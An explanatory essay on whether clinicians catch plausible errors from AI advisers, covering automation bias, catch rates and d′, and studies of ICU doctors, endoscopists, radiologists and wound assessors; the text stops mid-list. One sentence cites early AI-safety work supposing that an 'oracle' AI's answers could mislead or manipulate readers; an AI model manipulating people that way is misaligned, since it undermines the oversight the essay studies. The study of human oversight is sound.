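# Do people still catch an AI adviser's errors when the errors look plausible?

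## Why keep AI as an adviser, and what does that assume about its mistakes?

An AI system has an advisory role when it makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Medicine has used this arrangement for decades in clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician alerts, diagnoses or treatment recommendations for a particular patient. It ranges from simple warnings about drug interactions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. The usual reason for keeping such software in an advisory role is safety, because it will sometimes be wrong and a trained person can catch the mistake before it affects the patient. How much safer this makes patients depends on how often the person catches the mistake. Researchers have measured this in medicine by deliberately giving doctors wrong computer advice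 and counting how many follow it.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, describe an imaginary but ordinary case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain, takes a history, and orders blood tests and an ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Then, as the department's guideline requires, she consults a newly bought AI system, which she believes diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. The screen shows a 76% likelihood of condition A, along with the treatment for A. Condition B gets 13%, and eight rarer conditions, C to J, share the remaining 11%. A is a reasonable diagnosis that broadly fits the symptoms, so she starts the treatment. But the patient has condition E, which makes that treatment very risky.

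Nothing on the screen looked odd, and the right answer was included in the 11%. If the percentages are accurate, about a quarter of patients with this readout have something other than A, so even a system that is working correctly will regularly give this kind of wrong advice.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for the advisory role goes like this:

1. The AI only recommends. It cannot start a drug or send a patient home.
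2. Some of its recommendations are wrong.
3. The person who decides notices the wrong ones and sets them aside.
4. So the wrong recommendations do no harm.

The case for keeping AI as an adviser depends almost entirely on whether people notice its mistakes. Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems err, and a hospital decides at installation whether the software can act by itself. If a doctor accepts every recommendation, the system is effectively automatic, even though she signs off on its decisions, and patients suffer every one of its errors. If she spots every wrong recommendation, even a mediocre system does little damage, although the software and the formal division of labour are the same.

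Medical software that can only advise cannot give a drug without a person's approval, and the doctor has a chance to add what she knows about the patient before deciding. But this helps catch the software's errors only if she uses that chance to check its advice.

Holm and colleagues doubt that professionals make full use of their power to overrule an AI adviser. They write that AI systems advise and professionals decide, but they call this statement "bland" and ask whether it will describe what happens on a ward. They suggest that, to a junior doctor, overruling the system may feel much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. The doctor in their example is short of time, and her employer has told her both to use the system and to trust it. They accept that a professional who follows very obviously flawed advice may be negligent, but they claim that in many circumstances even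 a conscientious one will predictably act on wrong advice.

Holm and colleagues expect hospitals to buy these systems once the software makes fewer errors than an experienced clinician, even though it will still make some. A reviewer will then often be correcting an adviser that is better at the task than she is. She can still catch its errors without being more accurate overall, as long as she knows something relevant in the particular cases where the software goes wrong. Whether she does is an empirical question, but the basic argument for keeping AI as an adviser depends on assuming that she does.

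### Who relies on it

Early writing on AI safety also considered having AI advise while people act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building powerful AI as a "tool" like Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. The same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, partly because its answers could mislead or manipulate readers.

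The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a version of the advisory-role argument to decide which software it regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is non-binding, but the four criteria it interprets are law, and software must meet all of them to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss with one another, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The last criterion applies the advisory-role argument by requiring that the developer intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently,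 so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends several ways to make such a review possible. Developers should state what the software is for and which patients it suits, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should show the professional what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for a review. So it does not plan to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but a program that uses the same data to predict an event within 24 hours remains under its oversight. According to a commentary in the National Law Review,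 FDA used to treat urgency mainly as a sign that software was replacing judgement. It now also considers urgency, together with the degree of automation, when it judges whether a professional can review the advice.

By that standard, the chest-pain system would probably count as a medical device, since it serves an urgent decision. For exempt software, FDA's criterion ensures that doctors can review a recommendation, but a doctor who has the guideline, the input data and time to check them can still agree with a wrong one. The agency adds that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their design meets the criterion.

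European law also favours keeping AI as an adviser. Holm and colleagues point to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Official guidance applies this to decisions about access to health services and requires meaningful human involvement, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, given in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and override their output. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act calls this automation bias and mentions in particular systems that provide recommendations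 for people to act on.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, including medical devices, that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says one reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

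For medical AI, even the 2028 date is uncertain. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical device law the primary framework for such products, and the proposal is still pending, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament was due to vote on reforming the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

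The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, because the Act puts the duty on providers, it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism has merit, since a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients a junior doctor sees in an hour.

### Automation bias, commission and omission

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in 1996, when computers had taken over much of the work of the cockpit, to describe people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the display shows an engine fire, even though the other instruments look normal. In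 an omission error, the person misses a problem because no alert draws attention to it, as when a gauge shows falling oil pressure but nobody looks at it because no alarm has sounded.

Much of the early evidence came from simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, a researcher at NASA, had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded far less often than those who flew on the instruments alone. An earlier study, *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. When they described their decisions afterwards, many of the pilots remembered seeing confirming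 signs that had never been there.

That false memory matters for anyone who hopes to find out about checking by asking people whether they checked.

Kate Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed the clinical evidence in 2012. Holm and colleagues take their definition from that review, in which users "over-accept" computer output as a shortcut that replaces vigilant searching and thinking. The same two kinds of error apply in hospitals. As an example of commission, the infectious-disease article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were unnecessarily treated with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An omission error would be a doctor failing to look for a dangerous rhythm because the software had not flagged it.

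The FDA uses the same two terms in its guidance, and automation bias is now part of the wider debate about AI safety. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

A commission error does not prove automation bias, which is a tendency to skip checking. The junior doctor might have carefully rechecked the ECG and blood results and still concluded that A was the best explanation, because on the evidence she had, it was. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a warning to be more vigilant can only help someone who was not being vigilant.

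### Absurd errors and plausible errors

An absurd error is wrong advice that a competent person can recognize as wrong without checking, such as a dose a hundred times too high or a pregnancy test for a man with a broken wrist. A plausible error, such as condition A in the chest-pain case, is wrong advice that a competent person could mistake for correct advice unless they checked it.

The same recommendation can look absurd to one doctor and plausible to another. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of an LLM that recommends starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Prompt treatment is right for most people with HIV, but when the fungus has reached the membranes around the brain, starting at once raises the risk of death, so specialists wait some weeks. An infectious-disease consultant would notice the error immediately, but a general doctor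 who knows the usual rule and has never come across the exception would probably find the advice reassuring.

Whether people catch an error also depends on what the screen displays. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. Asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but the hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. The algorithm had learned the good outcomes without the reason for them. The error is plausible if the software prints only "low risk", but almost any doctor will see that something has gone wrong if it adds "because the patient has asthma". LLMs may make errors harder to catch, since fluent and assured wording can convey more confidence than the content deserves. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* raises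 this as a reasonable worry, though the studies it covers did not test it directly.

Absurd errors also take much less work to catch than plausible ones, because a doctor can spot them just by reading the advice. Reading alone doesn't show her which recommendations contain plausible errors. To be sure of catching those, she would have to check every recommendation, including the great majority that are right, and the software would then save her very little time.

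### How researchers measure catching

The two basic rates are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. To measure both, experimenters have to know which recommendations are wrong, so they have to plant the errors. Most studies do this with written patient cases, called vignettes, or with stored medical images, but some put unsafe advice into a simulated intensive care unit.

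A catch rate combines noticing an error, rejecting the advice and reaching the right answer, which need to be measured separately because a person can do some of these without the rest. The junior doctor might notice that the ECG does not quite fit condition A but follow the advice anyway, because the guideline favours the system or because she worries about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it. She might reject the advice without noticing anything wrong, because she dislikes computers in general. Or she might notice the problem, reject A and treat for B, which many studies would count as a catch but which would not help a patient with E, who needs the right answer.

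Some doctors who appear to follow an AI's wrong advice would have been wrong without it. Only a comparison with people who face the same cases unaided can show which errors come from the AI. The NASA study *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how participants handled exactly the same events with and without an automated aid, so the researchers could attribute the omission errors to the aid rather than to general inattention. The comparison also showed that people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly, a benefit that an experiment containing only failures would have missed.

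Some researchers compare each participant's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. A change from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice is called a "negative consultation". Goddard and colleagues recommended this as a measure of automation bias because it isolates the errors that the advice caused. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used it with 28 trained pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. The pathologists did the task alone, then repeated it with AI predictions after a two-week gap, working under time pressure on half of the images each time. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate of negative consultations was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in the studies that Goddard and colleagues had reviewed.

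The 7% rate of negative consultations is easy to misread as a catch rate of 93%. Suppose an AI gives 100 doctors the same wrong diagnosis. Before seeing it, 60 of them had the right answer and 40 had already made the same mistake as the AI. After reading the advice, 15 of the 60 switch to the wrong diagnosis and the 40 keep theirs. Negative consultations, in which a doctor gives up a right answer for a wrong one, then come to 15% of all the doctors, or 25% of those who started with the right answer. But 55 of the 100 end up with the wrong diagnosis, so the catch rate is only 45%. The advice caused 15 of those errors, but the safeguard failed in all 55 cases. The case for keeping AI as an adviser depends on that second number being small, because it assumes that doctors will stop wrong recommendations, including those that match a mistake they were already making.

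Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in 100 doctors would have erred unaided, about 50 in 100 would err with the wrong advice.

When the answer is a number, such as a tumour percentage, people can also move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

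weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means that she ignored the advice, and one means that she adopted it completely. According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues summarise, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. The measure treats good and bad advice alike, so it cannot show whether people should have moved.

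That leaves the problem of reviewers who differ in how suspicious they are. A high catch rate can come from a good eye for errors or from a habit of saying no. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The formula assumes that the reviewer finds each recommendation dubious to some degree and rejects those above some threshold. Wrong recommendations seem more dubious on average. In the standard model, d′ is the number of standard deviations between the average for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones, and it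 stays the same wherever she puts the threshold.

Take four invented reviewers who each see 100 wrong and 100 right recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but no discernment. (The z-score for 100% is infinite, so analysts subtract half a case from each count. Her rates of rejecting wrong advice and right advice both become 99.5%, and the difference between their z-scores is zero.) She would rank best of the four on catch rate alone, but a hospital that employed her would have no reason to own the software, because she would reject all of its advice.

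The comparison between the careful and the suspicious reviewer is less obvious but comes up more often in practice. The suspicious reviewer is no better at telling errors from good advice, and catches more errors only because she doubts more of what she reads. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it errs in 100 of 1,000 recommendations, she stops 15 more errors than the careful reviewer but also rejects 198 more good recommendations. Losing some of those will be harmless, but others will be diagnoses that patients needed. A warning label or training course that raises the catch rate may only have made careful reviewers suspicious, and researchers can't find out whether it has if they show people only wrong advice.

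A reviewer's d′ also depends on the errors she faces. A doctor who wrongly rejects 10% of good advice will catch about 96% of absurd errors if her d′ against them is 3, but about 22% of plausible errors if her d′ against those is 0.5.

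## Do clinicians reject advice that is plainly wrong?

Clinicians mostly do reject plainly wrong advice, and the best evidence comes from a mock intensive care ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) tested 38 intensive care doctors there, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Every simulated patient had sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to start failing. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the ideal dose for a particular patient.

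### A ward round with a faulty adviser

Each doctor saw six patients. For each one, she read the handover note and the chart, looked at the monitor, examined the mannequin if she wished, and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a common vasopressor) for the next hour. She then saw the AI's doses on a screen, with four kinds of explanation. She chose her own doses again and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

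The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to give the doctor some reason to trust the system. That made 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past patient data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

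The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. For seven of the 13 unsafe recommendations they would have let through, the doctor asked for a senior opinion, and Festor and colleagues reason that the senior would most likely have rejected the dose. Counting these requests as rejections raises the figure to 92% and leaves six unsafe recommendations unchallenged.

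The paper's abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Doctors also wanted a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the matching figure for safe advice must be at least 36%. Many of these requests had little to do with the AI, since doctors had already wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw its advice, though unsafe advice raised that share to 57%. Junior doctors asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so 92% is a fair estimate only for a ward where a junior can easily reach someone senior, and 83% is the better figure for a doctor deciding alone.

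In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their decision. Both were juniors who had meant to stop an unsafe dose but then allowed it.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. After unsafe advice, their eyes settled on the AI's screen 37% more often than after safe advice. But they did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin, where they could have checked the advice. They seem to have recognised the danger from the dose itself and from what they already knew about the patient. That was enough to catch errors this absurd, but the eye-tracking data showed no sign of the checking that a plausible error would have required. This is weak evidence about what doctors would do on a real ward, because it comes from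 only 19 doctors, all of whom had assessed the patient minutes earlier.

A doctor could refuse to let the AI give its dose and still move her own prescription towards it. This effect seems to have been strongest among doctors who also asked for senior help. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's advice, and the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. When the AI only advises, the patient receives the doctor's prescription, so a catch rate based only on whether doctors would stop the AI's dose will miss some of the harm.

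### What "unsafe" meant

Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose. They took this approach from an earlier safety analysis of a real sepsis algorithm, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). That analysis set out four hazards. One was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Another was giving no vasopressor and hardly any fluid to a patient whose blood pressure is low. The paper calls such decisions "obviously" dangerous.

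One patient in the simulation was a 33-year-old woman with infected, leaking heart valves, who was receiving noradrenaline at 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The safe recommendation was to halve the dose. The unsafe one was to raise it to 0.47, almost twelve times her current dose, and to give her fluid at nine times the safe rate. An intensive care doctor can see that this is wrong without looking anything up.

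Festor and colleagues accept that their definition may make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) call the unsafe cases "deliberately extreme" in a companion eye-tracking paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Doctors deciding alone, with time to think, still failed to stop 17% of these doses, so that figure is best read as a minimum. The experiment doesn't show how many would have stopped a dose of 0.08 when 0.04 was right.

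Some of the 17% may have been reasonable disagreement, though. In the hospital records behind the 2022 analysis, clinicians had given little or no treatment in 54% of the instances of very low blood pressure. The paper suggests that they may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Doctors who piloted the simulated cases largely agreed on which advice was unsafe, so such disagreement probably explains only a few of the misses.

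The Imperial team's workshop abstract *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* draws a broader conclusion, describing the unsafe doses as "potentially hallucinatory" and connecting them with the false statements that LLMs invent. An LLM could invent a twelvefold overdose, but it could also invent an ordinary-looking dose for the wrong patient, and the experiment included no advice of that kind.

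### Telling good advice from bad

The doctors' 83% looks less impressive beside the 29% of safe advice that they also stopped. Putting both rates into the formula for d′ gives:

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) ≈ 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

We calculated this d′ ourselves, and with so few trials the true value could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 1.9. The doctors could clearly tell safe from unsafe recommendations, but part of their high catch rate came from a readiness to stop recommendations of either kind. If they had stopped only 10% of the safe ones, with the same d′, they would have caught about 59% of the unsafe ones.

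A hospital would probably not tolerate for long doctors who blocked 29% of good advice. The rate is surprising because the researchers had explained to the doctors that disagreeing with a dose was different from thinking it dangerous. One likely reason they blocked so much is that their own first choices for the same patient varied widely, so a dose the researchers considered safe could look risky to a doctor who would have prescribed a very different one. If so, 1.5 understates how well they could spot a truly dangerous dose.

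Because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, the experiment cannot show how much those rejections would have harmed patients. Diagnoses are easier to score. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong.

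### Endoscopists and a hesitant AI

Two older studies also found that people followed good advice more than bad, and neither used extreme errors. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths from real colonoscopies and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, the type that can turn into cancer. They judged every clip alone and then, at least two weeks later, again with a commercial AI system that displayed its own diagnosis. Laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the right answer.

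The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% when they used the AI. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice divided those odds by 1.85. If an endoscopist alone has an even chance of diagnosing a growth correctly, correct advice raises that chance to about 78% and wrong advice lowers it to about 35%. The endoscopists were therefore swayed more by correct advice than by wrong advice, but wrong advice still made them much less accurate. Their overall accuracy rose because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

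Part of this selectiveness came from the display. The AI updated its label as the video played, so the label could switch between diagnoses or disappear, and the endoscopists read this as a sign that the AI was unsure. When they had originally disagreed with the AI, they adopted its view 89% of the time if it seemed very confident, but only 28% if it seemed very unsure. The cue was useful because the AI was right in 91% of the cases where it seemed very confident and 67% of those where it seemed very unsure. Reverberi and colleagues warn that an AI whose apparent confidence was unrelated to its accuracy could mislead its users.

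The experts were worse than the non-experts at separating good advice from bad. Wrong advice reduced the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the non-experts. Reverberi and colleagues think this was mostly due to caution, because the experts were more willing to accept a false "adenoma", which is a safer mistake than missing a real one.

### Call screeners and a broken score

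The other study examined accidental errors and decisions made by staff at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, making some of the displayed scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

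The tool marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They investigated 66% of marked reports, but only 57% of those marked in error. The difference was larger when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen the right reports, since social workers who followed up these investigations opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, against 15% of the rest.

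This is probably the most encouraging result of the three for anyone who wants to keep AI as an adviser, since it comes from real decisions by people who did not know that anyone would study them. But most of the errors were small, and staff still followed more than half of the false mandatory marks. The study also doesn't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Staff did not ignore the tool, since their decisions followed its risk estimates more closely after its introduction than before. But they had also heard the caller and could open the family's records, including the history that the tool was miscounting. They may have protected children by giving this information more weight than the score, without ever scrutinizing the score itself.

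De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and they leave open whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

### What the three settings share

In all three settings, people could reach an answer without the AI. The intensive care doctors examined the patient and settled on a dose before they saw the advice. The endoscopists could see the growth, and the call screeners had the call and the records. All of them had also trained to do the work unaided. So when the AI was wrong, its advice tended to conflict with something they already knew or could see, which gave them a reason to hesitate.

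But an independent view helps a clinician catch an error only if it differs from the advice. In the chest-pain case, the junior doctor's own findings also pointed to condition A.

Clinicians may fail to reject wrong advice even when they later see evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a drug. Both groups responded equally well, but the doctors, who saw how each patient responded, still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

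*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the broader literature, supports both findings from the older studies. It reports that people agree with incorrect AI advice less often than with correct advice, but that the incorrect advice still often makes their diagnoses worse.

### How far the results carry over to a ward

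The Imperial doctors had good reasons to be on their guard. They knew that they were in an experiment about AI, and they wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. They had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. A third of the recommendations they saw were dangerous, a rate that would be unacceptable in a real product. After every recommendation, somebody asked them whether they would stop it, which doesn't happen on a ward. The sample was also small and came largely from one London hospital trust, and an unusually high share of the participants (21%) had experience of AI research.

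However, clinicians can still accept wrong advice when errors are frequent. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, slightly more than half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones.

Evidence from working clinics is less reassuring than the simulation. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) covers an LLM adviser in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 115 of the adviser's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 22% of these cases and partly in another 37%. They did not act on it in 42%, about half the rate at which the Imperial doctors stopped unsafe doses. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because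 the clinicians, patients, measure and advice all differed. The evaluators found that 99% of the LLM's responses were in line with local clinical guidelines, so most of the harmful recommendations must have come in responses that otherwise followed those guidelines.

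## What do clinicians do when wrong advice is plausible?

Clinicians often follow wrong advice when it is plausible. Three of the main experiments report enough detail to calculate a catch rate, and clinicians in those experiments corrected between about 20% and 60% of the wrong recommendations. By contrast, intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of the extreme doses. The studies had different participants and tasks, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

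### Mammograms with the wrong category

Radiologists sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps determine the patient's next step. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. If software suggests category 3 for a mammogram that belongs in category 4, the suggestion looks plausible, and the radiologist can find the mistake only by interpreting the image herself.

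In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms each, with a suggested category for every one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists in all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8% and very experienced radiologists 45.5%. On average, then, inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists corrected five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in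 the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it had only five members, while the other groups had 11 each.

The same figures give an estimate of d′, which measures how well readers told right suggestions from wrong ones. Inexperienced readers rejected a right suggestion and gave a wrong category 20.3% of the time. They corrected wrong suggestions about as often, so their d′ was roughly zero. It was about 0.2 for moderately experienced readers and about 0.8 for very experienced readers, compared with 1.5 for the intensive care doctors. The readers' values are minimums, because the percentages of correct ratings don't count readers who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category.

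When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers' ratings leaned towards it more than three times as far as those of very experienced readers. In practice, that kind of mistake means extra scans and biopsies for women who do not need them.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall from 80% to 20% compares wrong advice with right advice, and the right advice had presumably raised the 80%. If inexperienced readers would have scored 50% alone, right suggestions raised their score by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The scoring may also make the errors look more serious than they were, because choosing category 1 when the answer is 2 counts as a mistake but changes nothing for the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists,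 avoids this problem by grouping categories that lead to the same care.

Two later imaging studies did include unaided readings, and their results are more mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries, with and without AI marks, for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Some of the marks were on harmless features that look like aneurysms, such as an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off.

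On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers judged 63% of cases unremarkable when reading alone and 23% when using the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The most experienced readers resisted errors that misled the inexperienced ones, although each group had only three people.

The other study used a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and gives each a score out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess the same cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. Of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

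The AI's scores on one of these mammograms may explain why. It had put three marks on the image, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers who see a false category 4 get no such reassurance. The AI did much more damage when it failed to mark a cancer, because readers then found 39% of the cancers instead of 71%.

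### A yes-or-no question about wounds

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a simpler question. In it, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether wounds in photographs had macerated edges, where the skin has turned soft and pale from staying wet too long. They judged some images alone and then six with an AI recommendation, making 1,338 assisted decisions in total.

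The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct as when it was incorrect. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with incorrect advice (odds of 1.5 to 1), they would be right about 94% of the time with correct advice (odds of 15 to 1).

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues showed 210 participants six recommendations each, half of them wrong. The researchers had told participants to expect recommendations, but not that some might be wrong. Counting each "not sure" as half an agreement, participants agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations on average and so caught about 61%.

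That is the best catch rate among these experiments, but the question had only two answers. Someone guessing at random would also reject half of the wrong recommendations, and half of the right ones. A radiologist choosing among several categories is much less likely to guess correctly.

It is also unclear how wrong the wrong recommendations were. Experts from two German university hospitals had assessed the images beforehand to determine the right answers, but clinicians often disagree about maceration. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, puts their agreement at 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No laboratory test can verify maceration either, so some participants who "followed wrong advice" may have had a defensible opinion.

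### Draft replies to patients

In the imaging studies, the clinician still had to enter an answer of her own. Much newer software writes the answer for her. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with their clinicians' inboxes, where it drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 such drafts. Four of the drafts contained an error:

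- a misspelled drug name
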